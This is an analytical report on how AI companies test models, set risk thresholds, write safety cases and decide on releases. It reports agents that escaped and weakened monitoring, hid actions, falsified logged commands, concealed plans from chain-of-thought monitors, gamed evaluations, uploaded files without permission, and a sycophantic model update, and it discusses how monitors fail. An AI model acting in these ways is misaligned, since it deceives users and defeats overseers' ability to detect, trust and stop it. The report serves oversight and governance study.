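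OpenAI has since introduced Control Room, a system that blocks further model output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. It does not rely on the research job to shut itself down, and if Control Room fails, it refuses all requests from research jobs. This would have fixed the mechanical failure in September, but it does not shorten the time people take to decide, and indecision seems to have caused part of the delay.

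Detecting one escape also doesn't show how many others went undetected. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities in the July version of the monitoring system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI disclosed that agents doing internal coding work had weakened its monitoring, and said it had no satisfying explanation yet.

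### What tests can miss

Some dangerous abilities take a long time to find. Testers had up to six months with GPT-4 before its release, and an anonymous source familiar with that work said they discovered dangerous capabilities only two months in. If that account is accurate, a one-week assessment would have missed those capabilities. Windows Central's *This is a recipe for disaster* relays this account from an April 2025 *Financial Times* investigation, which also found that OpenAI had recently given testers just days for its latest models. OpenAI replied that automation had made the tests faster. Automation helps a company repeat tests it already has, but it helps less with abilities nobody has thought to test for.

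Benchmark scores can also make a model look better or worse than it is. The July evaluation contained impossible tasks, which an honest agent would have failed regardless of skill. It could also have produced false passes. Wijk and colleagues believe that agents had a way to pass without doing the task as intended, and held back only because they expected a check that OpenAI had not implemented.

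Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, also makes test results harder to interpret. OpenAI studied models that do a lot of "metagaming", or reasoning about how a task will be monitored or rewarded, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is the opposite of the usual worry, that a model behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on what a model thinks the test measures. For example, a model that thinks it is in a hacking contest might treat a warning as part of the puzzle.

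Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so these tests seem more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often a model will misbehave. A developer can have some confidence in a finding that a new model is safer than the last, but much less in an estimated rate such as one violation per thousand tasks.

A test loses much of its value once models pass nearly all of it. If one model scores 98% and a far stronger one scores 99%, the developer learns little about the difference between them. The wide uncertainty in METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 had a related cause. Harder tests take time to build, and they go out of date. According to OpenAI, models may easily recognise an environment as artificial even if it seemed realistic to the previous generation. Until better tests exist, a developer that cannot rule out a danger can treat the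 model as dangerous. OpenAI did this with Astra in August, when it extended monitoring to all of the model's work with tools because the model might have Critical cyber capabilities.

Monitoring has a similar weakness, because much of it depends on chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is easy to catch. But when OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, it acknowledged that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to SMARTmania's Czech article *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring*. OpenAI also found in 2025 that models aware of the monitoring can learn to keep their plans out of their written reasoning, ARY News reports. A drop in the number of flags may therefore mean that the model is behaving better or that it is hiding more.

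Activation probes do not need the model to write anything down, but OpenAI is still studying whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. Records of agents' actions are not fully reliable either. In about 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified some of the commands they appeared to run, though only on a small scale. Comparing these records with network logs helps because an agent would have to falsify both consistently.

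### What developers learn only after release

Rare failures are hard to find before release because tests are small compared with real use. Suppose a model does something harmful once in 100,000 tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of showing the failure, and the developer would need about 300,000 tasks for a 95% chance. A product that handles a million tasks a day would produce it about ten times in that day. These estimates assume that the test tasks resemble real ones, but customers will use the model in ways the testers did not imagine.

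Real use is also the only direct way to check whether a model behaves as it did in tests, and it is how OpenAI discovered the gap in its metagaming models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists monitoring after release and experience with other deployed models among the sources for its risk assessments, so evidence from one model can change the assessment of the next.

Misuse is even harder to test for in advance, because it depends on what people try and whether they succeed. Developers investigate suspicious accounts and sometimes publish the results. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page lists an investigation of influence operations that combined AI with older techniques. These investigations show which attackers use a model and for what, but they cover only the misuse the company detects.

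Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to report weaknesses, bring in people who think differently from its own testers. They work best for faults a participant can demonstrate, such as a reliable jailbreak. A participant who sees only the public product would struggle to find out whether an internal model is hiding something.

Incident reports could fill part of that gap. NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) describes a framework for investigating and disclosing misalignment, which OpenAI introduced in September with six initial reports. In one case, an agent uploaded files to the internet without asking the user, to obtain a citation. All six cases came from training or evaluation. An analyst quoted by NPR welcomed the framework but pointed out that it is internal and voluntary, so OpenAI decides what counts as reportable.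 In a lawsuit filed in November, California's attorney general alleges 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The two numbers may be based on quite different definitions, and without a common reporting standard, nobody outside the company can work out how often such incidents happen.

Some evidence appears only in use, which gives a developer a reason to release a model in small steps rather than test it indefinitely. This works when the early failures are minor and the company can withdraw the model or repair its safeguards. It does not work for a model whose first serious failure could be catastrophic. It also does not work for a model with published weights, because the developer cannot observe how people use their copies or take them back.

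## Turning evidence into a decision: thresholds and safety cases

A developer with test scores, monitoring data and incident reports still has to decide whether to proceed. Most frontier safety frameworks settle part of that decision in advance through if-then commitments: if a model reaches capability X, then safeguard Y must be in place or work stops. Because the company chooses X and Y before it knows which launch they will delay, it has less reason to tailor them to that launch.

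### The parts of an if-then commitment

A complete if-then commitment includes a threat, a capability threshold, the safeguards required at that threshold, and what happens if those safeguards are missing.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and cause a catastrophe with it. The safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, access controls for trusted users who need exemptions, a continuing search for jailbreaks, and security controls. Anthropic promises to keep these at least as strong as they are now.

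Developers can't have students build weapons to test whether a model would "significantly help" them, so they test for proxy capabilities instead. For example, according to the Frontier Model Forum, Meta lists "PhD level proficiency in biology" as a capability that could make a biological attack feasible. A model might have that proficiency and still be of little use to someone struggling with laboratory equipment.

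A higher threshold covers novel weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. Anthropic compares what the team could do with the model to what it could do using only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed baseline, the threshold would rise with every new generation of models, because the team could always have got nearly as much help from the previous one.

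At this higher threshold, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to jailbreak the model or steal its weights. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing type of protection to more uses and share the most worrying routes to such weapons with policymakers. It therefore commits to weaker safeguards than it thinks the danger calls for, and attributes this to the difficulty of acting alone.

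Anthropic has also changed its stopping rule, and without a firm one, an if-then commitment is closer to a plan. The company used to promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Since February 2026, it has promised delays only in certain situations that depend on its competitors, though it can still choose to pause in others.

OpenAI still attaches a stopping rule to its two thresholds. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new routes. If-then commitments like this work only for dangers that someone has already learned to define and test for. OpenAI's thresholds apply only to risks that meet five criteria, including being measurable. In 2025 the company put sandbagging, long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards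 in a separate research category because they did not yet meet the criteria. The following year, OpenAI's own agents weakened its monitoring.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, while a risk threshold sets a tolerable probability of harm, such as at most one mass-casualty attack carried out with the model's help in 10,000 years. Risk thresholds are closer to what the public cares about, since a very capable model may be safe with good safeguards and a weaker one may be dangerous without them.

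Developers mostly use capability thresholds because they cannot estimate the probability of harm well. Suppose that between 10 and 1,000 people a year seek a model's help with a biological weapon, that safeguards fail to stop between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 of them, and that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20 of those who get help succeed. The expected number of attacks is then between one in 100,000 years and five a year. Unless a developer can narrow this range, it cannot tell whether it has met a limit of one attack in 10,000 years.

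Nuclear engineers can draw on past failure rates of components, as the Forum points out, while numerical risk estimates for AI often come from experts. AI developers also have to predict what malicious people will try, which matters less in aviation, where most safety work concerns accidents.

Once a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable with safeguards in place. OpenAI asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether its own "appropriately mitigate" it. These criteria are risk thresholds without numbers, so a company can specify in advance which capability will trigger the decision and still leave itself free to decide how much risk is acceptable.

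The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, disagrees with this method. Its paper *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that any list of worrying scenarios and warning signs will be incomplete, perhaps fatally, because frontier AI may do things nobody could have expected. MIRI would instead have developers estimate the total risk to society and halt any approach whose risk exceeds its expected benefits. A total would allow for dangers missing from the list. But if estimates for a single, well-studied threat can differ by a factor of 500,000, adding a guess about unknown threats will not make the total more precise, and the estimate would mainly force a developer to state how worried it is.

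### The inconclusive result for Claude Opus 4.6

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, roughly the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic added that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

If Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. It did much of this anyway in a report on the risk of sabotage, which it published along with its determination that the model had not crossed the threshold. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable.

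Acting as if Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold was a sensible way to handle the doubt. If the model was in fact below it, Anthropic had only written a report that was not strictly required. This approach would have been much harder if the threshold had called for a safeguard that did not exist yet, such as security against the best-resourced attackers, because Anthropic would then have had to hold the model back.

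Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the AI R&D-4 threshold. Its current threshold for automated research is much higher. It is met only if the pace of AI progress doubles or models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Sabotage now has a separate threshold, which applies once it is plausible that widely trusted AI systems with access to sensitive assets could make a later catastrophe substantially more likely. Separating the two makes sense, because a model's opportunity for sabotage depends on its access as well as its research skill. Still, Anthropic removed the old threshold just as it was having trouble showing that its models were below it.

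### Who has to prove what

When tests show neither danger nor safety, a developer can proceed unless somebody shows danger, or wait unless somebody shows safety. The better default depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that going ahead leads to some harm, H the size of that harm and D the cost of delay. If waiting would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile when p × H is greater than D. For a harm 10,000 times as costly as the delay, a probability above 0.01% is enough. A lack of evidence of danger rarely brings the probability that low. For small or reversible harms, the same formula usually favours going ahead. (If a competitor would cause the same harm anyway, waiting achieves less.)

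A company that must by default wait for evidence of safety before releasing a model has a reason to start testing early. But evaluators can prove that a model has an ability by eliciting it once, and they can't prove that it lacks one, however many attempts fail. A company that waited for proof of safety would never release anything, so this default needs a standard for how much evidence is enough.

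The wording of a threshold can implicitly set the burden of proof. Anthropic's sabotage threshold applies when sabotage is "plausible", so the company must start making the case for safety while it is still unsure. Its automated-research threshold instead applies once the company determines that the conditions hold. If plausibility had been enough for this second threshold, METR's judgement about mid-July suggests that it could have taken effect almost four months before Anthropic announced that it had been crossed.

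In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", Help Net Security reports. At the time, its evidence of danger from Astra was only preliminary. On 30 November, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed waiting as the default for the whole industry. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems.

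### Building a safety case for internal deployment

A safety case is one way to set the standard of evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, and holds that developers should be able to explain why they believe their own systems meet this standard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* emphasises that a safety case applies only to a given context. A case for use by 50 engineers, for example, does not cover use by the public.

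Suppose a company wants its engineers to use a new model as a coding agent. It starts with a falsifiable claim that, over the next three months, the model has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm by working against the company if it can access the company's code but not its monitoring systems.

The company then divides the claim into sub-claims that it can test separately. Mowshowitz quotes four that Apollo Research is assessing at OpenAI, and these appear first in the table below. The table adds a final sub-claim, the evidence and the gaps to complete the example.

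| Sub-claim | Possible evidence | Known gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Review of training tasks and of how they were scored | Reviewers may overlook a flawed task |
| Strong tests and red-teaming do not elicit subversion | Attempts by skilled testers to provoke it | The model may recognise the tests |
| The model has not attempted subversion in internal use | Logs from a small pilot | A short pilot may miss rare behaviour |
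| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind subversion | Planted violations and replays of old incidents | The model may not write down its plan |
| Staff can stop the model in time | Timed shutdown drills | Staff may hesitate, or the shutdown may fail |

The last sub-claim is necessary because detecting a problem does not stop it. NDTV reports that in September OpenAI's monitors caught an escape quickly, but staff took hours to stop the run. Before this incident, an argument that covered only detection would have looked sound.

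The third sub-claim depends on evidence from internal use, which doesn't exist until internal use begins. The company can start with a few users and little access, then expand both as logs accumulate. It can also cite experience with earlier models, but that evidence is weaker the more the new model differs from them.

Next, the company checks whether the pieces support the claim. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model attempts serious sabotage during the three months. If monitors catch 90% of such attempts and staff stop 90% of those in time, together they prevent 81%, and the remaining risk is 0.19%, almost twice the limit. If shutdown drills raised the share of caught attempts that staff stop in time to 99%, the risk would fall to about 0.11%, which is still too high. The company would have to improve its monitors, restrict the model's access or hold the deployment.

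These percentages would be rough guesses in practice, and the calculation may be too optimistic. A model that can hide its aims from testers can probably hide them from monitors too, so monitors that catch 90% of planted violations may catch far fewer real ones. Anthropic also notes that very capable AI systems might do much of the research behind a risk assessment, so reviewers would have to consider whether those systems had manipulated the evidence.

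### OpenAI's requirement for training runs

OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases on 28 September 2026. They cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under the guidelines, the team responsible for a frontier training run should document how it handles alignment, containment and monitoring before the run starts or continues.

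For alignment, AI agents and people review the training tasks for flaws that would reward cheating. Staff also track whether the model recognises tests, and the run may not proceed if this recognition exceeds set limits. Automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, because training on it could teach the model to hide its reasoning. For containment, OpenAI recommends continuing to attack its own sandbox and keeping transcripts where nobody can alter them.

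*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes what happens after the document is written. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case. If a later discovery, such as a new security flaw, could invalidate it, OpenAI should immediately activate a plan to pause every affected run. A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. These two rules make the assessment continuous, because a run stays approved only while the argument remains valid.

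OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice at the time. Raj reports that by 12 November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job with an agent. These jobs include evaluations as well as training, so the rule would have covered the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack. On 18 November, OpenAI confirmed that it had introduced safety cases and said its new requirements were slowing releases.

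In under two months, OpenAI went from proposing safety cases to requiring them for much of its research. For moves to internal and external deployment, it describes a required "safety review", which is a looser term. Outsiders also cannot tell from an approval how good the argument was, since a rule that only requires a safety case could be met with two pages or two hundred.

### What a Risk Report must argue

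Anthropic makes its overall argument in Risk Reports, in which it has committed to explain which threats it considers, what its models can do and tend to do, and how well its safeguards work. For each threat, it must analyse the risk that remains after safeguards and discuss whether its models have crossed the relevant threshold. It must also give an overall assessment and its plans for reducing the risk.

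Each report also reviews earlier decisions, which lets readers compare the company's predictions with what happened. Anthropic must disclose where its safeguards fell short of what it had described and where it missed its published safety goals. If it began using a riskier model internally between reports, it must discuss whether that decision still looks reasonable given what it has learned since.

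Finally, Anthropic must explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and if so, why. A safety case fails if the risk is unacceptable, but in a Risk Report Anthropic can acknowledge a significant risk and still argue for going ahead. If that argument relies on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose, the company must provide further analysis.

Anthropic's policy gives no method for weighing benefits against risks. A cure for a disease and a small chance of a pandemic have no obvious common unit, and the people who benefit may not be the ones in danger. When Anthropic relies on marginal risk, it may also count its ability to contribute to safety research and policy as a benefit. A company convinced that its influence is good could justify a lot of risk that way. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, agrees that decisions about acceptable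 trade-offs should reflect public discussion and society's priorities. Publishing the argument lets the public discuss it, but Anthropic still makes the decision.

### Objections and replies

A requirement to make a persuasive argument is harder to enforce than a measurable rule. A test score such as xAI's leaves little to dispute, but competent reviewers may disagree about whether an argument is strong. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good assessment, but argues that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or be too cautious. It also says that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. Models do outgrow tests quickly, which supports Anthropic's position. But a company can still include firm limits in a broader argument, as OpenAI proposes to do for models that recognise when they are being tested. If a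 model exceeds such a limit, the run stops, even if the rest of the argument is persuasive.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's guidelines a good aspirational list but worries about OpenAI's habit of enumerating risks. He wants the company to do everything on the list, but he would not consider the result a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. The written dissent partly addresses this worry, since a person looking for gaps may find a risk that the original team missed, but it cannot help with risks that nobody at the company has imagined.

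The people who write safety cases also assess them. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and argued in *The Atlantic* in October that AI firms are not being "nearly careful enough". The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that he blames a culture of rushing from launch to launch more than any missing rule. If he is right, staff will rush safety cases too. OpenAI responds that it keeps strengthening its practices, and its guidelines make senior leaders accountable for the safety cases behind their training runs.

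Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, any of whom could object, and plans to use outside reviewers more widely. It thinks third parties should ultimately decide whether developers' arguments are adequate, and its critics largely agree. Until such third parties exist, Anthropic's own executives make that judgement.

Companies can also move a vague threshold when a model gets close to it. OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It was also tightening its safeguards, so the rewrite may not have been an attempt to escape them. Anthropic replaced its automated-research threshold in February and revised the new one in April and July. Since the July revision, the threshold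 no longer applies if progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic reasons that progress would then probably continue at the same pace. But progress held back by a temporary chip shortage, for example, could speed up sharply once the shortage ended.

Early thresholds were guesses about models that did not exist yet, and a company that never revised them would keep applying any mistakes they contained. Anthropic's revisions also did not make its threshold unreachable, since the company declared the revised version met in November. A company that changes a threshold could remove much of the suspicion about the change by publishing how its current models measure against both the old and new wording.

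## Who inside a company can hold a model back

A threshold or a safety case can delay a model only if somebody has the authority to enforce it. Inside an AI company, a person or committee may have any of four powers over a release. An adviser can recommend a hold, but the people in charge can ignore the advice. Someone with a veto can stop the release without persuading anybody. Someone with a right to be informed can object, though sometimes only after the release. The power to replace the decision-makers seems the strongest formally, but it is slow and hard to use over a single launch.

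Companies tend to call all of these "oversight", which makes a committee that only receives briefings sound much like one that can say no.

### Anthropic

At Anthropic, two people normally make the final decision: the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. They approve each Risk Report and, under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any deployment or development plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, passing on the report and the feedback that staff gave on it. (The board and the Trust have to approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk.)

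The Officer's other duties include approving relevant development and deployment decisions, reviewing major contracts and ensuring that safety work has enough resources. If both signatures are necessary, the Officer has a veto. But the policy does not specify what happens when the Officer and the chief executive disagree, or who appoints or can dismiss the Officer. In October 2024 the job passed from one Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, to another, Jared Kaplan, who was also chief science officer. A co-founder can stand up to a chief executive more easily than most employees could, but he also owns part of the company and has his own research to advance.

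The board can veto changes to the policy, so the two executives cannot rewrite the rules alone. Its power over an individual model mostly comes after release, when it could order a withdrawal or dismiss the chief executive. That may be enough if Anthropic can withdraw the model before much harm occurs.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the Trust as an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company, who can select and remove some of its directors. Trust-appointed directors now hold a majority of the seven board seats, according to Anthropic. The trustees choose their own successors in consultation with the company. They are also entitled to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. In April 2026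 the Trust gained regular briefings and the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report.

The trustees cannot stop a launch directly. They would have to persuade or replace the directors, who would then have to overrule the chief executive. Outside reviewers may receive the report a week after the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so their findings could arrive more than five weeks after the decision. When Anthropic created the Trust, it also allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

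### OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises, except that it decides whether an ambiguous case falls under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can reappoint them. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes every final decision, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster". The group is supposed to recommend measures that disrupt the company's plans as little as possible.

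The Safety and Security Committee is above the executives and belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Under the framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee could also delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with California's attorney general that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.

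OpenAI's committee has a real veto, and a stronger one than Anthropic's policy gives its board in ordinary cases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release. The committee also can't act on a problem it hasn't heard about, and OpenAI does not promise to bring it every decision.

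OpenAI says that, for the purposes of EU law, the directors of OpenAI Ireland oversee the company's management of severe risks. But OpenAI Ireland is a subsidiary, and a parent company can normally replace a subsidiary's directors.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. Google (2026) says an AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and Alphabet directors complements the forum. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes another council, co-chaired by Helen King and the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, that reviews research and projects against the company's principles and advises the teams responsible.

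Google DeepMind added a governance section to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. Under it, the company cannot broadly deploy a model until an internal body has approved a documented safety case, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company policies. But *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a generally favourable review, finds the new section thin and objects that the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

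| Power | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Staff who review Risk Reports; the Trust | Safety Advisory Group | Responsibility and Safety Council |
| Approve or veto a release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate; the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | Launch Review forum |
| Be informed | Board and Trust, normally after the decision | Safety and Security Committee; staff on request | Alphabet directors on the AGI Futures Council |
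| Replace those who decide | The board, most of which the Trust selects | The company's board, which the Foundation appoints | Google and Alphabet |

### The removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors used their power to replace the chief executive on 17 November 2023, when four of the six voted to dismiss Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Three of the four were outsiders without equity in the company, as designers of such boards want. But more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Employees also stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Within five days Altman had an agreement to return, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

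OpenAI's March 2024 summary of a review that the law firm WilmerHale conducted for a later board attributes Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. That May, Helen Toner, one of the four directors who dismissed him, said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, the new chair, responded by pointing to the review's conclusion. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a board that can't trust what it is told about safety has no way to judge it, even if no particular product alarms the board.

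In either version, the directors had a clear legal right to act but could not enforce their decision. The company's value lay largely in its staff, who could quit, and the board had given them little explanation. Anthropic's trustees would face the same difficulty if they tried to remove a popular chief executive.

A narrower power might have a better chance of working. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework a month after the crisis, and *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* describes a hierarchy with the board at the top. An order to postpone one model does not force employees to choose between the board and their employer, and directors can justify it with test results that employees recognise. The delay would still cost money, but it probably would not lead the whole workforce to leave.

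### Required reviews and reporting lines

When a model cannot advance without a review, the safety team can hold it back by withholding approval, without having to win an argument against a launch date. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, described such a rule in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes her as saying that people are "unable to proceed with their workloads" until the requirements are met.

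Glaese's job title covers both research and safety, and people disagree about whether one person should be in charge of both. Her role grew in July, when OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left and the company put the safety department under her. According to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a Turkish news report, the chief research officer, Mark Chen, argued that the merger would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development, product design and launch decisions. His argument is a serious one, since a separate department that first sees a model a week before launch can do little except object. But one executive responsible for both research progress and safety can now settle conflicts between them, and the people above her may never hear of it.

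The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, saying that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Nobody disputes that senior staff in separate teams now handle these subjects, but Constantin worries that no single team has an overview of them any more. Jain presumably has one, but also has to run a department. In December 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI was advertising for a head of preparedness who would build threat models, run evaluations and set risk thresholds. The results would feed directly into release decisions.

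A separate reporting line is useful only if it leads to someone who can overrule the person in charge of the launch. At OpenAI, that would mean a line from the safety staff to the Safety and Security Committee that staff could use without their managers' permission.

### Promised computing power

Safety researchers at an AI company need chips for their experiments, as do the company's other teams. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged to give the effort, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

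The team lasted less than a year. One of its leaders, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A few days later Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. In his public reply to Leike's post, Altman agreed with him and said OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it, but did not mention the 20%.

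The pledge was also less generous than it sounded. It promised the team 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, which would be only 5% of the total if that total later quadrupled. OpenAI did not specify how much the team would get each year, so it could have withheld most of the computing power until the fourth year without breaking the pledge. It published no figures that would let outsiders check whether it was on track.

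In August 2026 OpenAI said it was increasing the computing power it devotes to understanding how its systems reason and act, The Free Press Journal reports. Unless the company also publishes the amount it started from, the increase will be even harder to check than a pledged percentage. To protect research during a busy launch season, a pledge would need to specify a share of current capacity and a figure for each quarter, and give someone outside the research leadership the authority to release the chips.

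### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic tries to protect safety work by publishing goals. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, introduced in February 2026, sets out plans for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. All full-time staff, the board and the Trust get the full document, and the public gets a redacted version. Anthropic plans to research unconventional security measures against the best-resourced attackers. It also plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats from models and human insiders.

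Anthropic hopes the Roadmap will act as a "forcing function" for work that requires sacrifices from several departments and can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. A manager who wants engineers for a security project can point to a published goal and date, which is more persuasive than a private request.

On 2 April 2026, just over five weeks after the policy took effect, Anthropic reported that it had met two goals: launching its planned security research projects and finishing an internal report on how different data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Both were fairly easy to finish on time. Anthropic replaced the first with more detailed goals for carrying out the projects, which will be a better test.

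The Roadmap's goals are not hard commitments. Anthropic says it will strive not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot meet it, and it has to disclose any goals it misses. The prospect of embarrassment can therefore push the company to do safety work, but a missed goal does not delay a model's release. Tying even one or two goals to the next major release would change that, though it would also cause some delays over goals that later turn out not to have mattered much.

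### Protection for staff who object

Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of its policy anonymously or by name. They have a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Complaints about the Officer can go to a board member. The board gets quarterly updates that include unsubstantiated reports, so an executive cannot keep a complaint from the directors by dismissing it. Anthropic also promises to protect people from retaliation for reporting. In February 2026 it added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

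At OpenAI, any employee can raise concerns about violations of the Preparedness Framework or how the company implements it. Employees can also request a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with exceptions for highly sensitive information. Access to these summaries may matter as much as the ability to raise concerns, because employees need to know the basis for a decision to judge whether to object to it.

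Anthropic's reporting channel covers breaches of the policy. An engineer who thinks a release is reckless but follows every rule can't report it there, though they could comment on the Risk Report. Since January 2026, California law has offered some protection to employees who report a serious danger from catastrophic risk, but only if their job includes assessing or managing critical safety incidents. Other staff have to rely on general whistleblower law and their employer's promises.

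The promises have not always been reliable. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company or lose equity they had already earned. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. The company then released former employees from the agreements. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, and said it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns. Its policy now rules out clauses that would impede staff, former staff or job candidates in raising such concerns publicly, and allows anyone who signs a non-disparagement clause to disclose that it exists.

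### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Staff can also raise concerns without retaliation and still not affect the decision. In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI released it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

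In an account published on 2 May, OpenAI described the launch as "the wrong call". The company said it would in future treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative.

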